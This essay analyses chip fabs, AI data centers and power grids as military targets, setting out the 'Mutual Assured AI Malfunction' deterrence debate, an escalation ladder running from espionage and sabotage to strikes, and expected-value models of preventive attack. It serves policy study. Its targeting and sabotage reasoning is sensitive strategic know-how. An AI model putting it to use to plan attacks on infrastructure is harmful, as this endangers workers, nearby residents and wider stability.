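# Chip plants, data centers and power grids as military targets in a conflict over AI

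## What the infrastructure is and why it is exposed

Advanced artificial intelligence (AI) depends on infrastructure that is expensive, slow to build and fixed in place. Companies train and run AI systems on specialized chips. How fast these systems improve depends largely on the computing power, or *compute*, that the chips supply. The chips come from a small number of factories, most of them in Taiwan. They go into data centers, the largest of which use as much electricity as a city. The data centers rely on power plants, high-voltage lines and transformers.

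Strategists have begun to ask what would happen to this infrastructure if states competing over AI came into conflict. Several companies say they aim to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches people across a wide range of intellectual tasks, or superintelligence, AI much better than people at nearly all of them. A government that believed a rival was close to either might want to stop that rival. Anyone who has a trained model can copy it to another continent in hours, but nobody can move a chip factory that quickly, so the buildings are the part of an AI program that an armed force can most plausibly reach.

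### From the chip plant to the power line

The chain begins in a *fab*, a factory that makes computer chips by building circuits on silicon discs. Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips, has no fabs and sends its designs to Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC). *TSMC rides AI wave to net nearly 70% of global foundry market* (Focus Taiwan, 2026) puts TSMC's 2025 sales at $122.5 billion and those of Samsung, its nearest rival in contract chipmaking, at $12.6 billion. Those totals cover chips of every kind, but the most advanced all come from Taiwan, according to Joe Stockunas, who heads the Americas branch of the industry association SEMI. In the same interview, published by United Daily News (聯合新聞網) as *SEMI美洲總裁*, he said he thought the United States might have 40 percent of the capacity to make them by the end of the 2030s.

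TSMC clustered its plants in Taiwan partly because this simplified management and labor (The Business Times, *TSMC mulls multibillion-dollar Texas campus for more AI chips*). It is now slowly spreading out. It has expanded its Arizona plan to 12 fabs (Chen, 2026, *TSMC weighs margin hit against long-term AI payoff in US push*), the second of which should reach volume production in the third quarter of 2027 (Observer, 2026, *Chipmaking Titan C.C. Wei Eyes Texas as TSMC’s A.I. Demand Surges*). An earlier plan for six Arizona fabs would have put 30 percent of TSMC's most advanced capacity there, but chief executive C.C. Wei has called that share hard to reach because the company expands faster in Taiwan and faces labor shortages and air-pollution rules in the United States (United Daily News, *台積電衝先進製程*). Taiwan's economics minister, who has an interest in the matter, says American capacity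 will not catch up, citing plans for 16 more fabs and packaging plants in Taiwan (ANI, 2026, *TSMC Taiwan Capacity Unrivaled by US*).

*Advanced packaging* is the step that joins processor and memory chips into one AI chip. An AI processor needs a constant stream of data, so its memory has to sit beside it. TSMC both makes processors and packages them, and Tom's Hardware's *Why TSMC grew four times faster than its foundry rivals in 2025* lists this combination as one reason for the company's lead. A rival that matched TSMC's processors would still need somewhere to package them.

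The finished chips go into racks in a data center. One rack of 72 Nvidia chips uses over 100 kilowatts, about ten times as much as a rack in an ordinary data center, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers*. Epoch AI, a research group, tracks construction of the largest sites using satellite images and permits, and measures the sites by the power their computing hardware can draw. With the chips of 2024, a cluster of 100,000 needed about 150 megawatts (MW). Newer chips use more power. The design for a very large cluster in Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* works out to about 270 MW per 100,000 chips.

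The ranking of the largest AI data centers changes from month to month. On November 6, Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) put New Carlisle, an Amazon campus that serves the AI company Anthropic, first with 1,037 MW, ahead of SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 with 946 MW and OpenAI's Stargate campus in Abilene with 824 MW. In Epoch AI's database, updated later that month, Colossus 2 leads with 1,246 MW. These figures are estimates, and about one in five is off by more than a factor of 1.4. Microsoft's Fairwater campus in Wisconsin should pass them all in 2028, at roughly 2,260 MW.

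Such a site gets its electricity from the public grid, from gas turbines on the premises, or from both. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) notes that a gigawatt (1,000 MW) would supply around a million American homes. Few places can spare that much. The large transformers that step the voltage down between the long-distance lines and the site are also scarce. The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Data Centers at Risk* counts only two plants in the United States that can make the biggest ones.

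| | Fabs and advanced packaging | AI data centers | Power supply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number and concentration | TSMC alone has 72.5% of contract chipmaking by sales (Focus Taiwan, second quarter of 2026); 13 of its nearly 20 plants in development are in Taiwan (Observer) | 99 tracked sites with 15.7 gigawatts for computing; the five largest hold 28% of that (calculated from Epoch AI) | Spread over whole regions, but each campus hangs on a few local connections; US AI sites may need 20 to 30 gigawatts by late 2027 (Epoch AI) |
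| Cost | At least $20 billion per fab (The Business Times) | About $44 billion per gigawatt of server power, $30 billion of it for computing hardware (Epoch AI) | A site's own electrical equipment falls within the other $14 billion; outside plants and lines come on top |
| Time to build | About three years: TSMC broke ground on its third Arizona fab in April 2025, and output may start in 2028 (United Daily News) | 1 to 3.6 years from the start of construction to the first gigawatt (Epoch AI) | Over 55 months to process a request for a grid connection of 200 MW or more (Epoch AI); over two or over four years for a transformer, on data from 2023 and 2024 (Foreign Policy Research Institute gives both) |
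| What could stand in | Very little: Samsung sells a tenth as much, and TSMC's 3- and 5-nanometer lines, which make AI chips, are full (Focus Taiwan) | Other data centers, as far as they have chips to spare | Gas turbines on site; diesel generators for short outages (Epoch AI) |

The loss of a chip plant would cut the supply of new chips, but those already in use would keep running. AI developers would feel the shortage quickly, because the record for computing power at one site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, according to Epoch AI. An attack on a data center takes chips out of service at once and may destroy them. A power cut leaves them idle but mostly intact, so work can resume when the electricity returns.

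Data centers are also much less concentrated than fabs. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* estimates that the 86 sites it tracked in September 2026 held 44 percent of the world's AI compute. If power is a fair stand-in for compute, the five largest campuses account for perhaps an eighth of the world's total. Losing all five would seriously hurt the companies that use them, but most of the world's AI chips would still be working.

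### Why AI computing gathers on large sites

Training a model takes a long series of small steps. In each step, thousands of chips process a batch of data, calculate how the model's internal numbers should change, then pool their results and update the model before the next batch begins. In Epoch AI's worked example, a step takes about five seconds, and a 100-day run has 1.8 million steps. A chip that finishes early has to wait for the rest, so developers put the chips close together and join them with very fast links.

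Developers could spread a training run across distant sites. Epoch AI estimated that splitting a 10-gigawatt run among 23 sites on a 4,800-kilometer fiber-optic loop would lengthen it by at most five days, and that the network would add less than 1 percent to construction costs. Google has already split a run among neighboring data center buildings, and Nvidia has tested training between two sites 1,000 kilometers apart. Companies still prefer a single campus where they can find enough power, because it needs only one set of permits, is simpler to engineer, has fewer links that can fail and will suit whatever training method comes next. They are therefore concentrating their computing largely by choice, in peacetime, and a serious threat of attack could change that. Dispersal would limit how much a single strike destroyed, but it would not by itself keep a training run going, because a run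 that depends on 23 sites working in step can stall when one of them drops out.

Serving users, unlike training a model, consists of separate small jobs, and any data center that holds a copy of the model can do them. The site doesn't have to be near the user. A signal takes about 50 milliseconds to go from Texas to Tokyo, Epoch AI points out, while a model needs around ten seconds to write a thousand words. When a site goes down, its operator can send the traffic elsewhere within moments if chips are free. Often they are not, because demand for AI compute exceeds supply, as American Security Project's *Securing the Stack* (2026) stresses. Full protection against failure would mean duplicating entire systems, including the AI hardware. Users would probably notice slower answers and tighter usage limits before an outright failure.

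A training run stops if it loses its site. Developers save the state of the model at intervals, so if a copy survives elsewhere they lose only the work since the last save, but they lack a place to continue the run. The largest site, Colossus 2, has computing power equivalent to about 1.5 million Nvidia H100 chips. The next largest has the equivalent of about one million, presumably all in use already. Its owner could take chips away from paying customers and give them to the interrupted run, which a government at war might be more willing to do than a company.

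Size also makes the sites easy to spot. Their cooling equipment has to stand outdoors, where satellites can photograph it. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a proposal for a treaty to halt the most dangerous AI development, estimates that intelligence services could probably track data centers as small as about 10,000 H100-equivalents, less than a hundredth of Colossus 2's capacity. Developers racing to build superintelligence with today's methods could not hide their data centers the way the Manhattan Project hid its factories.

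Most of the largest known data centers are in the United States. Huawei's data center at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has an estimated 7 percent of the computing power of Colossus 2. China thus has less to lose at any one site than the United States, although Epoch AI does not claim to have found every site. Both countries keep most of their data centers at home. Jason Vogt and Nina Kollars of the US Naval War College, writing for the Modern War Institute in 2026, argue that this offers some protection, because only a very aggressive opponent would strike the homeland of a nuclear power. American companies' sites abroad and the fabs in Taiwan lack that protection.

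### Attack and deterrence

A *kinetic attack* destroys things physically, with missiles, drones or bombs, as Iranian drones did at three Amazon Web Services sites in the Gulf in March 2026. *Sabotage* is covert damage by cyberattack, insiders or agents on the ground. In 2024, hackers with ties to Ukraine's security service claimed to have almost completely destroyed a data center that Russian military and energy operators used, according to the American Security Project. Sabotage is usually harder to attribute than a missile strike, and the victim may not even be sure that an attack took place.

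Strategists also sort attacks by motive. A *preventive strike* is meant to stop a rival from growing stronger later, so the attacker can choose when to act. Israel bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981, long before Iraq could have had a nuclear weapon. A state launches a *pre-emptive strike* when it believes the other side will attack within hours or days. The standard example is Israel's assault on Egyptian airfields in June 1967, though historians still argue over whether Egypt was going to attack.

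*Deterrence by punishment* threatens an attacker with retaliation, as when a state warns that it will destroy one of the attacker's data centers for every one it loses. *Deterrence by denial* makes an attack unlikely to succeed, as when a company has so much spare capacity elsewhere that losing one campus would change little. Given the figures above, denial is a distant prospect for the most advanced fabs, which have almost no substitute. It is more realistic for serving users, if somebody pays for the spare chips.

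### A war over AI, and a war that reaches AI infrastructure

Data centers could be attacked in two kinds of conflict. In the first, a state attacks because it fears what its rival's next AI systems will be able to do and wants to delay or end the program. In the second, the war is about something else, such as territory or a regime's survival, and a state attacks AI infrastructure because it serves the enemy's army, matters to the enemy's economy or happens to be within range.

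The 2026 strikes belong to the second kind. According to the American Security Project, Iranian state media said that Iran had hit the Amazon sites to find out whether the United States ran military and intelligence work there. Vogt and Kollars add that Iran wanted to punish American companies and threaten further attacks. Neither account mentions slowing down American AI. *AI Sovereignty* (2026), which models competition between states over AI, also deals mainly with wartime uses when it compares data centers that train and run military AI to the airfields and missile silos on Cold War target lists. A war over Taiwan would most likely be of the second kind as well, since China's claim to the island is far older than the AI industry. Such a war could still damage AI development more than any strike aimed at a data center.

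Strikes in an ordinary war can show how much damage a data center takes and how fast its customers recover. They provide little evidence about whether a state would risk a major war to stop a rival's AI program, because no state is known to have faced that decision.

There are three competing views of how states would behave if they did face it. The first is that mutual exposure deters both sides from bidding for dominance, because each can wreck the other's AI infrastructure. The second is that exposure invites preventive attack, because a state falling behind may prefer to strike while it can still make a difference. The third is that the infrastructure becomes a *hostage*, an asset that a rival can threaten in order to restrain its owner.

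## The view that mutual vulnerability deters a race

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) makes the best-known case that mutual vulnerability deters a race for AI dominance. It was written by Dan Hendrycks, who directs the research organization Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt, who used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang, who ran the data company Scale AI when the paper came out. The paper argues that rivals will disable any state's bid for AI dominance, and that expecting this deters states from making one. It calls this idea Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction (MAD), the Cold War condition in which the United States and the Soviet Union could each destroy the other even after absorbing a nuclear attack.

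### Why a bid for dominance would fail

The argument starts from the threat that one state's large lead in AI would pose to the others. A government that alone had artificial superintelligence (ASI) might develop weapons that nobody could counter, or a way to disable its rivals' nuclear forces. If it lost control of the system, its rivals would be in danger along with its own citizens. Hendrycks and colleagues think the rivals' survival would be at stake in both cases, so the rivals would not need to work out which was more likely. Assurances of peaceful intent would count for little. Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, finds it hard to imagine anything Washington could do before it had ASI that would still bind it afterwards.

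The size of the gap between rivals matters, and so far it has been small. In the spring of 2025 Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, put China about six months behind the United States, and for that reason doubted that either would pull far ahead. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, a reply to the critics, argue that a few months could become decisive during an *intelligence recursion*, their term for AI research done entirely by AI systems. If each generation of AI designs the next one faster, a small lead could grow into a large one.

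Even some people who take superintelligence seriously doubt that it would let a country disable a rival's nuclear forces. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) cites the political scientist James Fearon, who argues that countermeasures could protect those forces even against a superintelligent opponent. A country that fell behind in AI would then keep its nuclear deterrent. But MAIM depends more on what governments believe than on what is true, and a state that wrongly feared for its missiles might still act on that fear.

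The second premise is that AI projects are easier to disable than to defend. The largest data centers are hard to build underground because they are so big and give off so much heat. Hendrycks and Khoja argue that the supply chain for the best chips is so fragile that a powerful state could block it for months or years. Most AI companies also guard their secrets poorly. A developer could fix some of these weaknesses, but it would have to spend time and money on protection while its competitors spent theirs on better models.

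The argument's next step is that governments with the motive and means to sabotage a rival's AI project would do so. This wouldn't take unusual foresight, because intelligence agencies already spy on rivals' technology and cyber commands already prepare to disrupt it. Not every rival would have to act. Russia has little hope of building superintelligence first, and Delaney thinks this may give it more reason than China to sabotage somebody else's attempt. A government planning to build superintelligence would have to assume that at least one rival would notice and cripple the project before it was complete, leaving the government to pay for a system it never got to use.

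### The escalation ladder

Hendrycks and colleagues call an attack on a rival's AI project a *maiming attack*. They arrange the options on an escalation ladder, where each step is more damaging or more open than the last. The first step is espionage to find out what the rival is building. Covert sabotage follows, then open cyberattacks, then physical strikes on data centers. At the top, a state threatens assets unrelated to AI, and the dispute becomes a general confrontation between great powers.

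"Superintelligence Strategy" treats strikes on data centers as a last resort and expects less escalatory measures to be enough in most cases. Security at AI companies is weak enough for a capable intelligence service to get in. A limited disruption may be enough, because the aim is to stop one state from pulling away from the others. One defender of the paper noted in the comments under Wildeford and Delaney's article that even stealing a model could therefore count as a maiming attack, since the thief catches up. Starting with less escalatory measures also gives the other side time to back down before any missile strike.

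David Abecassis doubts that sabotage would do more than slow an AI project. In *Refining MAIM* (2025), written for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, he points out that developers watch a training run closely and can return to an earlier saved version if something goes wrong. Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges, probably affected only 11 percent of those it could have reached. In tabletop exercises that Abecassis cites, where participants play out a crisis between governments, the American and Chinese sides commonly sabotaged each other's AI projects, and both continued more slowly. He admits that the sample is small, and the result depends largely on the players' assumptions about sabotage.

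Threats short of missile strikes could also become less effective over time. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, note that AI-improved surveillance may make covert sabotage infeasible. If projects also became very resistant to cyberattack, deterrence would rest entirely on the threat of missiles, which they consider dangerously unstable.

Covert sabotage also may not work as a warning. If nobody notices it, it delays the project without giving the owners a reason to stop. If they do notice, they can take it as a warning, but they can also repair the damage, tighten security and retaliate. Hendrycks and Khoja say that MAIM doesn't require anyone to identify the saboteur, because the risk of sabotage is a deterrent no matter who poses it. This seems right for a government deciding whether to start a project. The argument is weaker once a project is under way and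 the saboteur wants a specific concession, because the owners need to know whose demand they are meeting.

### Description and advice

*Superintelligence Strategy* predicts that MAIM is the default and will restrain governments once they recognize that AI projects are vulnerable and that rivals have reason to exploit this. It also recommends that governments keep the vulnerability and make the standoff safer. A person could accept the prediction or the recommendation without the other. One might expect China to sabotage American AI and think the United States should prevent it, or think mutual restraint is desirable but doubt that threats will produce it.

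Hendrycks and colleagues want governments to make the escalation ladder clear, so that nobody mistakes a limited act of sabotage for the start of a war. They recommend that states discuss which projects they would find intolerable and how they would respond. They also recommend placing large data centers far from cities, so that a strike would kill fewer people. In their view, transparency and inspection should help governments tell a dangerous project from an ordinary commercial service. Possible tools include ways to verify where chips are and AI-assisted inspections of data centers, which might confirm what a site was doing without exposing its owner's secrets.

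Hendrycks and Khoja add that states should avoid protecting their projects in ways that rivals could see as a drastic escalation. The United States and the Soviet Union set a precedent in the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972, when they agreed to limit their missile defenses, which left both exposed to retaliation. Delaney writes that someone who favors MAIM might likewise advise AI companies against the highest grade of cybersecurity, so that foreign governments could see what the companies were doing and disrupt it without resorting to missiles.

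That advice is hard to reconcile with another part of *Superintelligence Strategy*, which calls for keeping dangerous AI out of the hands of terrorists and rogue states. Companies would need security that stopped criminals but let in a major power's intelligence service. This is possible because large states have far more resources than criminal groups, but the gap between their abilities could shrink as AI makes hackers more capable.

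Hendrycks and Khoja's later reply to critics of MAIM also changes the forecast. RAND, an American policy research institute, published an essay in 2025 by Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr that warned of attacks based on poor intelligence. Jason Ross Arnold's *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025) argues that MAIM requires rivals to observe each other's progress, and that reliable observation is harder than its proponents acknowledge. Hendrycks and Khoja respond that these dangers come from any race to superintelligence, with or without MAIM. They write that rational states cannot avoid escalation without cooperation, and that their measures are meant to turn a default of "unstructured preemption" into something more stable.

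This is a reasonable defense of the advice, because an escalation ladder and inspections could be better than neither. But accepting it means giving up much of the original forecast. If rivals would by default scramble in a disorderly way to sabotage each other, then vulnerability alone does not deter, and deterrence depends on the stabilizing measures. Most of those measures require governments that distrust each other to agree.

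Nobody in this debate expects the standoff to be permanent. Hendrycks and Khoja want it to last for some years, until states can move to an arrangement with better verification. In Delaney's version, the United States and China would then raise their AI capabilities slowly and together, while each could still disable the other's projects.

### How MAIM differs from nuclear deterrence

MAIM resembles MAD mostly in name. Wildeford and Delaney list seven features that made nuclear deterrence work, including clear triggers, visible attacks and reliable retaliation, and find that AI lacks or may lack them. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that some of these features matter only for a threat to retaliate, and that MAIM is not such a threat. The table compares the two.

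| | Nuclear deterrence (MAD) | MAIM |
|---|---|---|
| What is under threat | The attacker's cities, industry and forces | The AI project; at the top of the ladder, other assets as well |
| When the deterring state acts | After a nuclear attack has begun | Before the rival's project is complete |
| The trigger | A missile launch, which radar and satellites can detect | Progress in AI research, which is gradual and partly hidden |
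| How the threat works | Punishment: the attack would bring ruin on its author | Mainly denial: the project would fail; punishment at the top of the ladder |
| What the threat requires | Weapons that survive a first strike, and knowledge of who struck | The ability to see and disrupt the project in time |
| Chance that the threatened action works | Very high | Uncertain, since developers can repair, rebuild or move |

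Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, sees the timing of attacks as MAIM's fundamental flaw. He argues that the Cold War stayed cold because neither superpower could gain by attacking first, since the other could still retaliate. MAIM instead depends on states always being ready to attack first. Hendrycks and Khoja accept the contrast and describe MAIM as preemption, comparable to American action against Iran's nuclear program. Most maiming attacks would be preventive rather than preemptive, because they would target projects that might become dangerous later. Hendrycks and Khoja would probably object that a rival's sole possession of superintelligence is itself an imminent threat.

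An earlier proposal, by Baum and colleagues in 2022, stays closer to the nuclear model. States would threaten to retaliate against anyone who attacks essential AI infrastructure, and rival AI powers could then coexist in relative peace. The threat would protect the same projects that MAIM leaves open to attack. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) reviews both this proposal and *Superintelligence Strategy*, among others.

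Denial also raises a problem that MAD does not have. A state that launches a nuclear attack risks losing everything, but one that ignores a threat of sabotage mainly risks losing its AI project. As the RAND essay observed, it would also lose the project by giving in, so it has little reason not to continue.

Suppose a government values building superintelligence at *V*, the attempt costs *C*, and sabotage defeats it with probability *s*. The attempt is worthwhile on average if (1 − *s*)*V* is greater than *C*. If leaders think superintelligence is worth a hundred times the cost of the attempt, sabotage has to work more than 99 percent of the time to deter them. That ratio is invented, but *Superintelligence Strategy*, the paper that proposed MAIM, describes the prize as world dominance and the alternative as subjection, which suggests a high one.

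MIRI reaches a similar conclusion without the numbers, arguing that a threat that only delays the project is too weak for stakes this large. A state would also have to threaten things other than AI as punishment, which would raise the risk of a wider war. Abecassis suggests deterrence could still work because governments often dislike gambles. Leaders who thought sabotage very likely might hold back even if the average outcome favored going ahead.

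Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM is useful even against a state that will not be deterred. Such a state would have to spend money on protection instead of research, and threats aimed at the most dangerous methods could steer it toward safer ones. If it pressed on through several rounds of sabotage, its rivals would know that it could not be deterred. All of this is plausible, but it describes a slower and more open race rather than the standoff the original paper promised, in which no state would dare to make the attempt.

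### Whether anyone would see the danger in time

Satellites can show governments the buildings, but not whether the chips inside are being used to answer customers' questions or to design the next generation of AI. The number of chips is not a reliable measure of danger either. AI is harder to count than planes or missiles, as Rendall and colleagues note, and even developers' own tests of what a system can do are imprecise.

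MIRI sets out seven conditions for successful deterrence. The first three concern the *red line*, the point at which the threatened response begins. It must be impossible for one side to take the forbidden action without crossing the line, the other side must be able to monitor the line, and both must understand where it lies. The remaining four concern the ability and will to carry out the threat, whether the penalty outweighs the gain, and whether the threatened government responds to penalties at all. Abecassis thinks MAIM's main weakness is its failure to meet the red-line conditions.

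Hendrycks had by then offered the example, quoted by MIRI, of thousands of AI systems doing AI research with no human involvement. He expected such a recursion to take months and to be detectable and open to sabotage. Abecassis objects that this is about as late as a state could possibly respond. AI development also approaches that point gradually, with each new model helping researchers a little more than the last. A company can take many small steps without any one of them looking like a reason for war, which strategists call *salami slicing*. By October 2026 Rendall and colleagues thought the early stages of such a feedback loop were arguably visible, given how much AI engineering relied on AI coding agents.

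Drawing an earlier line around particular abilities would be difficult. General improvements in programming also make a model better at AI research, so a ban on improving AI research ability would also cover much of the progress in programming. Developers can't reliably predict what a new model will be able to do, and they often make it more capable after training ends. A foreign government would have to judge these abilities through spies.

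The dispute therefore depends largely on how fast a recursion would go. Abecassis considers it plausible that one could outrun any response. Hendrycks and Khoja say that most projections allow months to years before a recursion produced superintelligence, which would leave rivals time to act. A recursion that took many years would create a different problem for MAIM. Delaney points out that the country behind could catch up by copying or stealing, and might never face a threat that justified an attack. MAIM works best when a recursion is slow enough for rivals to notice but fast enough to frighten them.

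Mazarr thinks the change will be too slow and uneven to produce a decisive moment. He expects superintelligence to arrive through many small advances, earlier in some fields than in others, often with years between a discovery and its practical use. He thinks neither Washington nor Beijing currently sees strategic defeat approaching. If so, the threat of attack is both less credible and less needed. Still, he concedes that leaders might act on a mistaken belief that a decisive moment had come.

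Hendrycks and Khoja also argue that a red line need not be exact. American generals have indicated that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response. They have never said how destructive, and no rival appears willing to test the limit. Laws also work with vague words such as "reasonable". Similarly, a government could leave its limits somewhat unclear, refine them through talks and, if talks failed, use a minor act of sabotage to show that a rival had gone too far. But Hendrycks and Khoja think a threat to act when a rival reaches "AGI" would be too vague to guide anyone.

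The comparison with cyberattacks shows that an unclear threat can deter. But a country knows when it has suffered a blackout, whereas a government might not know that a rival's AI had begun recursive self-improvement. A vague red line is tolerable if both sides can tell roughly how close they are to crossing it.

Inspection might solve this, and Hendrycks and colleagues argue that the threat of a maiming attack gives states the leverage to demand it. MIRI finds the argument circular, because a state needs inspections to know when a rival has crossed the line, but can only get them by threatening to act when the line is crossed. It could instead threaten other assets until the rival let inspectors in, but the rival would see this as blackmail. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that states would rather have mutual visibility than an all-out race, and that pressure can persuade reluctant ones. This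 explains why a government might want inspections, but doesn't show that threats would secure them before they were needed.

Abecassis would move the line back to things outsiders can observe, such as the manufacture of advanced chips or their concentration in large data centers. This would largely solve the visibility problem, but it would also stop all advanced AI, including uses that no rival sees as a threat. *Superintelligence Strategy*, by contrast, is meant to let ordinary AI development continue.

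### Whether a rival would believe the threat

Even a government that saw the danger might not act. Wildeford and Delaney point to the 2018 American nuclear posture review, which left open the possibility of a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. China's leaders might prefer the risk of American dominance to the risk of nuclear war. Hendrycks and Khoja cite much the same threat as proof that vague deterrence works. But if the threat keeps foreign hackers away from the American power grid, it should also help keep them away from American data centers.

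Custom is another obstacle, because training an AI model is a normal commercial activity today and governments don't consider bombing a data center in a rival's homeland a proportionate response to it. Hendrycks and Khoja expect this to change as officials grasp what is at stake, and note that MAD would have seemed absurd in 1930. But people changed their minds about nuclear weapons only after the bombing of Hiroshima and Nagasaki. Lonergan (2025), in *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence*, treats MAIM as an example of technologists' hype about how AI will affect deterrence, and many officials may share her skepticism.

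Both sides can cite precedents. Israel bombed the Osirak reactor, but North Korea tested a nuclear weapon in 2006 after years of American warnings, and no country attacked it. A nuclear test is a far clearer red line than any yet proposed for AI.

RAND researchers also object, in Mazarr's summary, that neither the United States nor China could hit the hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. This is a strong objection to a plan to shut down a country's whole AI industry. MAIM requires less, since a state would only have to stop the leading project, but how much less depends on whether the project's owner could continue it elsewhere. RAND's proposals have since moved toward making AI infrastructure harder to disrupt, as in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026).

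Delaney, who co-wrote one of the first critiques, later tried to quantify the forecast. He gives a 70 percent chance that China would expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone developed superintelligence. If so, he thinks it 60 percent likely that China would respond with attacks that delayed American AI by at least six months, and then 60 percent likely that the United States would back down rather than risk a world war. The product is about 25 percent. These are one analyst's judgments, and because the middle figure is the chance of actual attacks, the result is mostly the chance that sabotage would force the United States to slow down after it had begun to race. It is a poor measure of how often the threat alone would keep a government from starting.

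## The view that vulnerability invites preventive attack

The vulnerability that supporters of MAIM expect to restrain a government could also tempt its rival to attack. The middle step of Delaney's forecast is a 60 percent chance that a frightened China would attack American AI. Supporters can regard such an attack as enforcement, but critics see it as a preventive strike by one nuclear power on another, and think exposed data centers make it more likely.

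On this view, a state that expects to fall permanently behind in AI has reason to attack its rival's compute while it still can. German generals reasoned similarly in 1914. They believed that Russia's rearmament would make its army too strong to defeat by about 1917, and their chief of staff, Helmuth von Moltke, argued that if war had to come, it should come soon.

James Fearon explained in the 1990s why two sides may fail to make a deal even though war is expensive. The deal has to hold after the balance of power shifts, when the stronger side can break it. Scholars call this a *commitment problem*, and it is why a country's promises before it has superintelligence would not reassure its rivals.

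The argument works only if falling behind causes a lasting disadvantage. A country that is a year behind in jet engines can catch up, and would gain little by bombing its rival's factories. With AI, the fear is that the first country to reach AGI will stay ahead, and that fear could lead to war even if it turned out to be wrong. Frelinger and Mueller see the same fear behind an all-out race, in which each side expects the first state with AGI to gain an overwhelming and enduring advantage.

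### When a strike looks worthwhile

Four quantities capture most of the decision. Let *p* be the chance that the rival's project ends in domination, *V* the loss to the threatened state if it does, *s* the share of that loss that a strike would avert, and *C* the expected cost of retaliation. A state that does nothing has an expected loss of *p* × *V*. If it attacks, that loss falls to *p* × (1 − *s*) × *V*, but the state also has to bear *C*. A strike therefore looks worthwhile when

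*p* × *s* × *V* > *C*

Suppose that *V* is 100 and *C* is 20. The numbers in these examples are invented. A government that puts *p* at 0.3 and *s* at 0.2 gets 6, which is less than *C*, and does not strike. One that puts *p* at 0.9 and *s* at 0.5 gets 45 and strikes. An alarming intelligence report and an optimistic military briefing could move the same government from the first estimates to the second, and both the report and the briefing could be wrong.

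The table gives *p* × *s* × *V* for other combinations, again with *V* at 100. A strike looks worthwhile wherever the figure is above 20.

| | *s* = 0.2 | *s* = 0.5 | *s* = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| *p* = 0.3 | 6 | 15 | 24 |
| *p* = 0.6 | 12 | 30 | 48 |
| *p* = 0.9 | 18 | 45 | 72 |

If a strike averts only a fifth of the loss, it never leaves the attacker better off. Even a government certain that its rival would otherwise dominate it would gain 20, which only equals what it would lose by attacking. The case for attacking therefore depends as much on how long the damage would hold the rival back as on how dangerous the rival's AI would be.

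The chance of domination, *p*, is the chance that the project succeeds, that success gives its owner decisive power, and that the owner uses this power to dominate others. A government that thinks each step is 70 percent likely, given the ones before it, should put *p* at about 34 percent. Officials who never consider the three steps separately could easily arrive at a much higher number.

Between nuclear powers, *C* is mostly the risk of nuclear war. If leaders consider nuclear war three times as bad as domination, a 7 percent chance of it raises *C* to about 20, and a 15 percent chance cancels the gain of 45. Leaders would need great confidence in the other side's restraint to believe that bombing its homeland carried a lower risk than that. But if they consider domination just as bad as nuclear war, perhaps because they expect it to end their regime, they would accept any risk of war below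 45 percent for the same gain. Much of the disagreement about whether anyone would attack is about how leaders would compare these two disasters.

The inequality compares a strike only with doing nothing, but governments usually have other options. Suppose that stealing the rival's model would avert 40 percent of the loss at a cost of 2. With *p* at 0.9, theft brings a net gain of 34 and the strike brings 25, so the strike is the worse choice even though it satisfies the inequality. However, a country with little compute could run fewer copies of the stolen model, and theft would not protect anyone from an AI system that its owner had lost control of.

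A strike becomes less effective over the years, because the rival can spread its chips over more sites or find training methods that need fewer of them. But early on, when a strike would do the most damage, the government has the least evidence that the project is dangerous.

A government that puts both *p* and *s* at 0.5 would expect a net gain of 5 from attacking now. If it waits a year, it will learn whether *p* is really 0.9 or 0.1, which it considers equally likely, and it would attack only if *p* is 0.9. If *s* has dropped to 0.4 by then, waiting is worth 8 on average, so the government should wait. If *s* has dropped to 0.3, waiting is worth only 3.5, so it does better to attack at once, even though it puts *p* at only 0.5. Preventive attack is therefore most tempting when the opportunity disappears faster than the intelligence improves. The example leaves out the chance that the rival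 finishes during the year, which would favor attacking sooner.

### Comparison with a nuclear first strike

Nuclear strategists use the term *first-strike stability* for a situation in which neither side gains by attacking first in a crisis. Missiles that an enemy could destroy on the ground undermine this stability. A government that fears an attack on such missiles has a reason to fire them before they are destroyed, and its rival, knowing this, has a reason to fire even sooner. The economist Thomas Schelling called this the reciprocal fear of surprise attack, and it can lead to a war that neither side wanted.

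Data centers do not normally create pressure to strike first. If country A destroys country B's data centers, B still has its missiles, aircraft and army, and can destroy A's data centers the next day. If B had attacked first, the result would have been much the same, with both countries losing their data centers. Neither country has to attack early in a crisis for fear of losing its ability to respond.

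A trailing country might still want an exchange of attacks on compute. If A has ten times as much compute as B, and each destroys most of what the other has, A's lead shrinks. B would benefit even if A struck first, so its motive is preventive and it doesn't need to strike before A does. It can act in any month, which leaves time for warnings, negotiations and second thoughts. Mazarr is right that constant readiness to attack is dangerous, but being ready to attack is different from believing there are only minutes to decide.

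The comparison with missiles becomes closer if AI becomes a means of defense or retaliation. Suppose a country used a handful of data centers to run its missile defenses, direct its drones and carry out cyberattacks. Losing those sites would weaken its ability to fight back, and commanders who expected an attack would want to act while they still had them. The strength of this pressure would depend on how the armed forces set up their systems. Running a finished model takes far less compute than training one, so they could keep copies at many bases and still be able to respond after losing the large campuses.

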